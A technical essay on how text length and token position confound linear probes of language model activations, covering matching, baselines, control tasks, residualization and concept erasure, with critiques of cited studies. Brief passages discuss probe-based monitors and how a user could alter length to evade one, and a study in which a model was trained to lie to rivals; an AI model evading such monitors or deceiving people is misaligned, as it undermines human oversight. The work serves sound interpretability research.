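Epidemiologists call it over-adjustment when researchers control for a variable they should have left alone, although *The curse of dimensionality* notes that methodologists disagree on the exact definition. *Not always towards the null* mainly discusses one type, adjusting for a mediator, which is a variable through which the cause produces part of its effect. For example, the hormone aldosterone can raise blood pressure, which in turn can damage arteries. *Cortisol Co-Secretion and Clinical Usefulness of ACTH Stimulation Test in Primary Aldosteronism* cites a study in which blood pressure accounted for 45% of the association between aldosterone and calcium deposits in the coronary arteries. Controlling for blood pressure would hide that part of the association.

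The same can happen to a probe that makes no use of length. Suppose the probe measures only the model's uncertainty u, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each class, with class means 1 apart. Its AUROC is 0.76. Suppose also that answer length, in suitable units, is

L = u + e

where e is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Length alone then has an AUROC of Φ(1/2), or 0.69. Among answers of equal length, the class means of u are only 0.5 apart and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the probe's AUROC falls to 0.69 as well.

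By the earlier formula for two independent signals, the score of a probe that combined length with one other signal would also fall from 0.76 to 0.69. The researcher therefore can't tell a shortcut from over-adjustment by the scores alone, and has to find out why the lengths differ, for instance by generating several answers to each question.

Matching can also create a shortcut. Suppose answers get longer when the model is uncertain and when the question asks for more facts, and uncertainty is unrelated to the number of facts requested. Among answers of equal length, the uncertain ones will tend to come from questions that ask for fewer facts. A probe for uncertainty could then score well by detecting the number of facts requested, which didn't predict uncertainty before matching. This is collider bias, which arises from controlling for a variable that has two or more causes.

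Adjusting for length can change the sign of a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's activations move through their space while it solves programming problems. Without adjustment, the paths were less direct on harder problems in all models. After adjustment, which estimates the relationship at a given length, the paths were more direct on harder problems in the six reasoning models (median correlation 0.41), while comparable models without reasoning training showed almost no relationship (−0.04).

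### When a monitor may use length

A researcher who claims that a probe detects uncertainty has to show that it doesn't merely detect length. A developer who only wants to catch wrong answers can use length too, if length also predicts errors after deployment. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) serves both purposes by reporting results for its uncertainty score with and without length control.

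Answer length can be a strong predictor of correctness. Althoubi (2026) tested this on eight open models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965. Althoubi graded only the final answer, by exact match, so the labels were unlikely to favour short answers. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.521 to 0.798.

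However, length also transferred worst of all the signals. Its AUROC dropped by 0.079 to 0.220 between MATH-500 and four other benchmarks in all eight models. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the change in answer format probably explains part of the drop.

Further training can also change how length relates to correctness. On 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) reports that a model's correct answers averaged 212 tokens and its incorrect ones 281. After reinforcement learning with a standard method, the averages were 212 and 295. With so few problems, the change could be noise, but researchers who use a threshold based on length should recheck it after each round of training.

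A monitor that should stop a harmful answer midway can't rely on the answer's final length, because nobody knows it until the model has finished. A user who wants to avoid detection can also easily shorten or lengthen a prompt. And if a probe's accuracy comes mostly from length, the developer could count tokens instead of running the probe.

### Matching length distributions

The most common way to equalize length is to select texts so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths:

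1. Count the tokens in each text with the model's own tokenizer, including any chat template.
2. Divide the range of lengths into bins.
3. In each bin, find the class with fewer texts and randomly select that many from each class.
4. Score a length-only baseline on the selected texts to check that little of the difference remains.

Suppose that each class has 100 texts:

| | Short | Medium | Long | Total |
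|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Class B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Kept from each class | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

A rule that assigns longer texts to class A has an AUROC of 0.72 before matching and 0.5 after, counting ties as half.

Matching discards 40 texts from each class and changes the mix of lengths. Long texts fall from 30% to 17% of class A, and short texts from 60% to 33% of class B. A probe's score could therefore change because it has less training data or because the remaining texts are easier or harder to classify. Training a second probe on 60 randomly chosen texts per class, without matching, shows how much the smaller dataset affects the score. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem for brain scans. If researchers match men and women on physical strength, they lose many of the strongest and weakest people, and the classifier learns from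 a narrower range.

The result can also depend on which texts the random selection keeps. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a brain-imaging study, addressed a similar problem by repeating the analysis on 100 balanced subsets.

Researchers can also repeat texts from the smaller class instead of discarding texts from the larger one, and *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested both methods. In the example, using each short text in class A three times would match the 60 short texts in class B, and the medium and long texts in class B would need similar repetition. This keeps every text, but the copies add no information. All copies of a text must also go into the same set, whether training or test. Otherwise, the researcher will test the probe on texts it has already seen.

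### How close the match has to be

Matching prompts more closely by length leaves fewer examples. In Nabi's study, pairing MATH-500 and PopQA prompts of nearly identical length left only 20. Nabi then added two larger datasets and removed duplicates, which gave a pool of 97,477 prompts. Matching these in bins 10 tokens wide produced 200 prompts per class.

Length alone still separated the classes in the matched prompts with an AUROC of 0.66. Wide bins can leave such a difference in length, because in a bin from 20 to 29 tokens, one class may have mostly 21-token prompts and the other mostly 28-token ones. Length alone could not explain the probe's AUROC of 1.000. But a classifier based on the words in the prompts reached 0.991, since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words even when they are the same length.

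Matching on several variables requires many more texts. Five bins each for length, position and activation norm give 125 combinations, many of which may be empty in one class. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) matched words on their frequency, length, vector norm and several other features to test probes on a model's output vocabulary. When a bin was empty, the study relaxed the match, which preserves the sample size but can bring back some of the difference between classes.

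Matching the average lengths of two classes does not remove length as a confound. Suppose that half the texts in class A have 20 tokens and half have 40, while all those in class B have 30. Both classes average 30 tokens, and ranking the texts by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, but every text's class can still be identified from its length because only class B texts have 30 tokens.

A linear probe can use this difference because models often encode position along a curve. If the activations at positions 20, 30 and 40 were (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the second coordinate would be 1 for class B (position 30) and 0 for class A (positions 20 and 40). A length-only baseline should therefore treat each length bin as a separate category, or it could miss this pattern.

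Equal character counts, which Devbunova used, do not guarantee equal token counts. If a tokenizer averages four characters per token on ordinary English and two on formulas, a 120-character chat message will have about 30 tokens and a 120-character equation about 60.

### Matching the read position

A probe may read a token before the end of the text, so equal total length doesn't guarantee equal token position. For example, a 50-token prompt with a 20-token answer is as long as a 40-token prompt with a 30-token answer, but a probe on the last prompt token reads position 50 in the first text and position 40 in the second.

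Choosing the same type of token in every text doesn't equalize its position. Braun and colleagues take part of their uncertainty score from the marker that ends a reasoning trace. That marker comes later in the input when the trace is longer.

What researchers need to match depends on what the probe reads:

| The probe reads | Match |
|---|---|
| The last token of the whole text | total number of tokens |
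| A word inside the text | number of tokens before that word |
| The mean over an answer | position where the answer starts, and its length |
| The last token of a prompt, before the answer | number of prompt tokens |

In the last case, the classes can still differ in the answer-length estimates that Merzouk and colleagues decoded. Matching the classes on the length of the answers the model later writes would reduce that difference, but it could over-adjust if the property makes answers longer.

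### Padding with filler

Researchers can also add meaningless text to the shorter examples. This keeps every example, which is useful when there are few. The filler has to consist of tokens that the model processes. The padding that software adds to run several texts at once doesn't work, because it is masked out.

The main problem is that the filler can reveal the class. Suppose true statements have 20 tokens and false ones 26, and the researcher puts six filler tokens before each true statement. All texts now have 26 tokens, but only the true ones contain filler. Padding both classes to 30 tokens doesn't help, because the amount of filler then indicates the original length. True statements get ten filler tokens and false ones get four.

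Putting six filler tokens in front of each true statement also shifts its first word to position 7, while the first word of a false statement stays at position 1. Putting the filler at the end leaves the original words where they were, but the last token of the input is then filler, and the last token of the statement itself is still at position 20 if the statement is true and 26 if it is false.

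Filler can strongly affect a model's activations. When Nyoma padded honest prompts to the length of lying ones, the distance between the two groups' activations was about 0.35 in Phi-3 and about 0.10 in the other two models. To check for such effects, researchers can repeat the test with several kinds of filler, and with the filler in the other class. If the probe's scores change with the filler while the lengths stay equal, the probe is responding to the filler.

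### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" and "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia". If both country names have the same number of tokens, the sentences have the same length and their shared words are at the same positions, without any added filler.

The tokens have to line up throughout the sentence. Suppose "Zagreb" and "Slovenia" are two tokens each, and "Boston" and "Japan" are one each. "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" and "The city of Boston is in Slovenia" then have the same length, but "is" comes at position 6 in the first and position 5 in the second, so a probe that reads the activation at "is" would read from different positions.

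Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed such alignment in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* because they changed one sentence's activations using those of another, position by position. Their pairs were five-word sentence openings that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They required each word to end at the same token position in both sentences, and all tokens after the subject to be identical. Of 1,984 pairs, 252 passed every check. Many checks tested other things, such as whether the model completed both sentences correctly, so alignment alone excluded fewer pairs than the full set of checks did.

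Minimal pairs usually cover a narrow range of texts. The 1,984 pairs used only 248 nouns and four prepositions, so a probe that works on them might not work on ordinary prose. For some properties, close pairs may not exist. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) makes this point about grammatical constructions, and it probably applies even more to properties such as deception, where changing a single word is rarely enough to add or remove the property.

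### Crossing length with the label

The researcher can also create texts for every combination of length and label, for example 50 each of short true, long true, short false and long false statements. Length then carries no information about the label, and no texts have to be discarded. If long statements score higher than short ones among both the true and the false statements, length affects the probe's score even though it can't help separate these classes.

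One could make the long versions by adding the same clause to the true and the false statement, as in "The city of Zagreb, which has several museums, is in Japan". Because the clause appears equally often in both classes, it doesn't reveal the label, as filler added to only one class would. But it can change the task, because the clause is a true claim. The long false statement is then partly true, and a probe might respond to the clause instead of the claim about the country.

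Crossing one variable with the label doesn't equalize the others. Devbunova crossed prompt format with evaluation and deployment, but the four groups still differed in length. Natural examples of some combinations can also be hard to find, such as very long answers from a model that is certain.

The same approach works for position. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether replacing one of their own activations would change their answer. At most combinations of token and layer, the replacement usually had no effect, but at some it always changed the answer. A model could therefore have predicted most outcomes from the token and layer alone. To prevent this, the paper selected examples so that the outcomes were about equally common and no single combination dominated.

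Selecting examples can't fully remove the link between position and label if some positions always have the same label, because there are no examples of the other label to choose there. The researcher can either drop those positions or accept that they still predict the label. The same choice arises in length matching when one class has no texts in a length bin.

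## How much of a probe's score do length and position explain?

Researchers can estimate how much of a probe's score comes from length or position even if they cannot equalize the texts or they have already trained the probe. Some checks use only token counts, while others require changing the activations and retraining the probe.

### Length-only and position-only baselines

For a fair comparison, the researcher trains the probe and the length-only baseline on the same examples and scores both on the same test examples. A position-only baseline works the same way, but its only input is the index of the token that the probe reads.

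*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before the model writes a program, whether the program will be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

The baseline should include nonlinear terms, because a label doesn't always become steadily more or less common with length. In the earlier example, one class had only 30-token texts and the other had texts of 20 or 40 tokens, so ranking by length was useless even though length identified the class of every text.

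The baseline here needs a term that lets its score rise and then fall as length increases, such as the square of the length or a separate category for each length bin. Replacing length with its logarithm would not help, because it keeps the texts in the same order. In the code study, logistic regression on prompt length was sufficient, because nonlinear baselines did no better.

A pooled baseline can also hide differences between parts of a dataset. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which probed how models represent the methodology of sources, length alone had an AUROC of 0.81 across three subject domains combined. The AUROCs for the individual domains were 0.49, 0.85 and 0.94, because the prompt templates differed in length in only some of them.

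### Why subtracting the baseline is misleading

Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's does not measure the remaining signal, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing*. Activations might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on these activations would score below a baseline given only the word, even though the activations contain exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

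Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline's features and another on those features together with the activations. The difference between the two scores is the gain:

gain = score(length and activations) − score(length)

The earlier example with truth and length shows how this differs from simple subtraction. The two signals are independent within each class. Each has an AUROC of 0.76 alone, and together they reach 0.84.

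| Activations contain | Probe's AUROC | Probe minus length baseline | Length and activations together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Truth only | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Subtraction gives zero for a probe that uses only length and also for one that uses only truth. The gain distinguishes them, and it is the same whenever the activations contain truth. The gain is only 0.08, although truth alone scores 0.26 above chance, because AUROC gains are not additive. Hewitt and colleagues use the logarithmic loss to measure the gain in bits, which avoids some of this compression.

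Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can understate what the activations add. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly. A baseline using the model's output probabilities and features of the question, including prompt length, had an AUROC of 0.681, and a predictor using only the activations had 0.683. These scores differ by only 0.002, but adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05.

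The same study first trained a combined probe on a handful of surface features and 24,576 activation coordinates. The surface features received almost no weight, and the probe scored like one trained on the activations alone. The study fixed this by compressing only the activations before adding the surface features.

Even when a probe outperforms a length baseline, other simple explanations remain possible. In this study, a classifier using the words in the first 48 generated tokens did about as well as one using the activations. With information about the question's difficulty added to both, the activations' advantage across questions was only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

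### Comparing examples at the same position

Position-stratified evaluation removes position from the comparison. Suppose a dataset has 100 early examples, 80 of them positive, and 100 late examples, 20 of them positive. A score that reads only position gives every early example 1 and every late example 0. There are 100 positives and 100 negatives, which make 10,000 pairs:

| Positive example | Negative example | Pairs | Result |
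|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | positive ranks higher |
| Late | Early | 20 × 20 = 400 | negative ranks higher |
| Early | Early | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |
| Late | Late | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie |

If ties count as half, the AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80. Within each position, all pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a general formula for the highest AUROC that a variable with two values can reach by itself. They studied how much embeddings of medical images reveal about patients, but the formula applies to any labels:

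maximum AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

β is the share of positives that are early minus the share of negatives that are early. In the example, β = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which again gives 0.80.

If a probe scores reliably above this maximum, it must use information besides the two-valued position. A probe that scores lower may also use such information. Suppose a probe ignores position and ranks any positive example above any negative one with probability 0.75. Its pooled AUROC is 0.75, below the position-only score's 0.80. Within each position, its AUROC is still 0.75, while the position-only score's is 0.50.

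To combine the strata (the groups with equal position or length) into one figure, He and colleagues weight each stratum by its number of positive–negative pairs:

AUROC within strata = Σₛ n₁ₛ n₀ₛ AUROCₛ / Σₛ n₁ₛ n₀ₛ

where n₁ₛ and n₀ₛ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in stratum s. They recommend examining the separate scores too, since an average can hide a stratum in which the probe does well.

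### Small strata and wide bins

If positions or lengths take many values, the researcher has to choose between narrow bins with few examples and wide bins that leave some of the confound in place.

In a bin with five positives and five negatives, a useless score has an average AUROC of 0.50 but a standard deviation of 0.19. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is 0.04. AUROC is undefined in bins with only one class, so the result covers only lengths at which both classes occur.

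Wide bins, by contrast, control for length only partly. In the earlier example of statements averaging 20 and 26 tokens, length alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If we split the statements at 23 tokens and compare only within each half, length still has an AUROC of 0.66. With ten equally large bins, it falls to about 0.54. A probe that scores 0.66 within two wide bins may therefore be using only length.

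*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), which tests attention-based hallucination detectors, uses the smallest number of equally large bins for which every bin has at least 25 positive–negative pairs and a rank correlation between score and length below 0.10. It then subtracts the linear effect of length within each bin. Twenty-five pairs could come from just five examples per class, so results from single bins can be very noisy.

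Responses can't be binned by length when nearly all of them have the same length, but in that case length can hardly separate the classes either. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared detectors within five length groups on RAGTruth, but could not do so on another dataset, where 99.45% of one model's valid responses reached the 256-token limit.

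Scoring the length-only baseline within the same bins shows how much of the length confound remains. If the baseline scores near 0.50 and the probe scores well above it, the probe has a signal that length doesn't provide. A fall in the probe's score is harder to interpret when the property itself affects length, because comparing within bins may then remove some of the property's real signal.

### Control labels

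Control labels test what a probe can learn when the intended property is absent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) made a control task for part-of-speech probes by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

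A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it could have achieved much of that accuracy by memorizing.

Assigning random labels to words doesn't measure the effect of length or position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the method to position. They had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, then copied the activation at each reasoning token into another run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation positive if the model then answered correctly, and trained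 a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.

Activations from early in the reasoning are more often positive, so a probe could score above chance by reading position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probes to test this:

- For the origin control, they drew one random label for each position and gave it to every activation at that position. A probe can predict these labels on new questions only by decoding position.
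- For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at the same position. Early positions keep their higher share of positives, but the labels no longer depend on the question.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks, and selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
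| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more relevant because it contains the link between position and label that the real probe could exploit. That link raised the control probes only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real probes' performance. The origin control is more artificial because its labels change at random between neighbouring positions. A probe that can distinguish early positions from late ones may still be unable to predict those labels.

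Selectivity is again a difference between two AUROCs, so it doesn't equal the probe's score among activations at the same position. Shuffling also removes every link between the label and the question, so a probe would gain selectivity by recognizing easy questions or by detecting how long the reasoning will be, since traces at the same position can have very different numbers of tokens left. The control probes also used the weight penalty that suited the real probe, which may have lowered their scores somewhat.

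A high control score also has more than one explanation. The probing method introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same study indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for random labels. This assumption clearly fails for position, so a high score on the origin control may just mean that the activations encode position well.

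### Regressing length out of the activations

Residualization tries to remove the confound before training the probe. Let c be a vector of confound features for each text, such as its length and squared length. The researcher fits a linear regression that predicts every coordinate of the activation h from c,

h ≈ a + Bc

and subtracts the predicted effect of c:

h̃ = h − Bc

The researcher then trains a new probe on h̃. For a continuous target y, the partial R² that Mehta and Datta reported is a related measure:

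partial R² = (R²(c and h) − R²(c)) / (1 − R²(c))

If length explains 60% of the variation in y, and length and activations together explain 80%, partial R² is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. On held-out data, partial R² can be negative, which means adding the activations made the predictions worse.

The researcher should fit the regression on the training folds only and apply the same B to the test fold. If the regression includes the test texts, the residuals have zero correlation with length over the whole dataset, so any small positive correlation in the training texts comes with a negative one in the test texts. A probe that learns the positive correlation will make systematic errors on the test texts, and its score can fall below chance.

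One can residualize the probe's scores instead of the activations. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this for token count and the average log-probability of the response's tokens. It refits the regressions in every bootstrap replicate, so the confidence intervals include the uncertainty from the correction.

Removing length usually lowers a probe's score, but it can also raise it. In one of Althoubi's checks, removing length raised a correctness probe's AUROC from 0.466 to 0.510, though both are close to chance.

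In the code study, residualization lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. The researchers chose the layer and the weight penalty within the training folds and averaged over 50 splits, so this estimate is fairly reliable. But the drop of 0.039 can overstate how much the probe relied on length, because residualization may also remove part of the intended signal.

To see why, suppose one coordinate s measures falsehood and another coordinate l measures length. Both are one standard deviation higher on average in false statements, and they are independent within each class. Over all statements they are still correlated, since false statements tend to have high values of both. With equally large classes, the regression of s on l has a slope of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the residual is

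s̃ = s − 0.2l

The gap between the class means shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to 1.02. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to Φ(0.8/(1.02√2)) = 0.71, although s was independent of length within each class.

The same calculation applies to the code study. If its probe made the best use of prompt length and one independent signal, and the classes were equally large, it would score about 0.866 among prompts of equal length. After residualization it would score 0.842, which is the measured figure. Such a close match is partly luck, but it does show that more than half of the drop could come from residualization itself.

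### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) removes a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible. To remove length, a researcher can divide the texts into length bins and treat each text's bin as the concept.

The method rests on a theorem about class means. If every bin has the same mean activation, no linear probe can predict the bin better than a constant guess. The proof has three steps:

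1. A linear probe's average output over a bin equals its output for the bin's mean activation.
2. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, the average loss over a bin is at least as large as the loss of the average output.
3. If all bins have the same mean, the average output is the same for every bin. A constant guess with that value therefore does at least as well as the probe.

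LEACE makes the means equal with the formula

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P selects the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two bins, this removes a single direction.

Choosing the right direction to delete is essential, because deleting a trained probe's direction can leave the information in other directions. For example, if activations encode a value twice, as (y, y), a probe may read only the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves the value in the second. In *Refit the Probe*, a new probe trained after the original probe's direction was deleted came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

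*Trust, but Don't Verify* has a similar weakness. It fitted a regression to predict length from activations, then removed the regression's direction from the activations. The methodology probe's AUROC on other domains then fell from 0.92 to 0.79. But the regression's direction generally differs from the one in which activations covary with length, so some length information may have remained.

A nonlinear probe may still detect a concept after LEACE erases it, and LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. A linear score can also have an AUROC other than 0.5 when both groups have the same mean. For example, if all short texts score 1, while three quarters of the long texts score 0 and the rest score 4, both groups average 1, but the short text scores higher in 75% of short-long pairs.

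Another problem is that s̃, although uncorrelated with length over all statements, is negatively correlated with length within each class, because the correction subtracted 0.2l from a coordinate that was unrelated to length there. He and colleagues prove a general version for two classes and a two-valued attribute. If the attribute is associated with the label, any erasure that makes the attribute linearly undetectable both over the whole dataset and within each class must also remove the label's linear signal.

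He and colleagues propose an alternative called TC-LEACE, which equalizes the attribute's means within each class. In the example, this means including the label when estimating the effect of length, then subtracting only the length part. The slope for s is then zero, so s keeps its AUROC of 0.76, while the length coordinate l still vanishes. On chest X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. They tested it only on images, so its value for language model probes is unknown.

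### When removing the confound removes the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. They then residualized the activations, regressing out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

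The conclusion doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset:

| Reasoning mode | Dataset | Tasks | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | 250 | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | 250 | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | 250 | 2 |

Sahoo and colleagues assigned the mode by dataset, so "source" and "mode" are the same label. Regressing out the source subtracts each dataset's mean activation, which is also the mean for its mode. All three modes then have the same mean, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on those data. Accuracy would fall to chance even if the model represented reasoning modes perfectly and ignored format, so the fall is not evidence for either explanation.

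The other two variables, option count and response length, don't change this argument. The dataset already determines the option count. Response length varies within datasets, but the probe reads the last input token, before any response exists, so it could use only an estimate of that length. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may delete real signal. They leave to future work the less drastic test of removing only option count and response length.

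Their remaining probe results do not settle the question. A probe for the source dataset was necessarily also 100% accurate, since its labels were the same. The 33.3% accuracy they report for predicting the mode from option count alone looks like an error. Labelling every two-option task abductive and every four-option task deductive would be right for 500 of the 750 tasks, or 66.7%. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, and both have four options, so it doesn't depend on option count. It could be using vocabulary, topic, prompt length or reasoning mode.

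Their two other experiments are only weakly informative. In the first, they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three modes. The reasoning matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, which is above chance, but this result depends on how well the descriptions fit. In the second, they steered the model along the difference between two modes. The effect on accuracy was not reliably larger than that of steering along random directions (p = 0.286), but they tested at most 15 tasks.

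The datasets differ in so many ways that the probe may well be detecting format. To test this, researchers would need either several reasoning modes within one dataset, or several datasets for each mode so that they could train the probe on some and test it on the others.

### Labels that agree on all the training data

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". In the paper's example, a model playing a simple game learns a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either one.

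With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. One might conclude that the model had hidden the truth, but probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. (These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement.)

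Agreement between labels does not determine which one a probe will follow. In two other models, probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on conversations with rivals. In another experiment, two probes with perfect scores on held-out conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Length and position can be completely confounded with a label. If every false statement has more than 25 tokens and every true one has fewer, the two classes can't be compared at the same length. Residualization would then depend on estimating the effect of length correctly within each class, and on that effect continuing unchanged across the gap. The classes don't need to overlap completely in length, but the researcher needs some long true statements or short false ones.

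### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no activations, since they can show that the later ones are unnecessary or impossible:

1. Tabulate the label against length, token position, step number and source. If one of them determines the label, collect examples in which they differ, because no analysis of the existing data can separate the two.
2. Score length-only and position-only baselines, with nonlinear terms, on the probe's own data split. Add a norm-only baseline, and retrain on unit-normalized activations if it does well. If a baseline is at chance within a narrow confidence interval, that variable is unlikely to be a shortcut in this dataset.
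3. Score the existing probe within strata of the variables that do predict the label, and score the baselines in the same strata. This needs no retraining. Report the number of examples per stratum and how many strata dropped out.
4. Train a classifier on the confounds alone and another on the confounds and the activations, and report the gain on held-out data. Check that the confounds keep enough weight in the combined classifier.
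5. If the probe reads many tokens from each text, shuffle the real labels within each position and train a control probe on them, with its own choice of weight penalty.
6. If the strata are too small, residualize or erase the confound within the training folds and train a new probe. Compare corrections estimated with and without the label, and confirm that a fresh probe can no longer predict the confound within each class.
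7. Test the probe on new data in which the confound has a different relation to the label, ideally the opposite one. This is the most expensive check, but it does not depend on having modelled the effect of length correctly.
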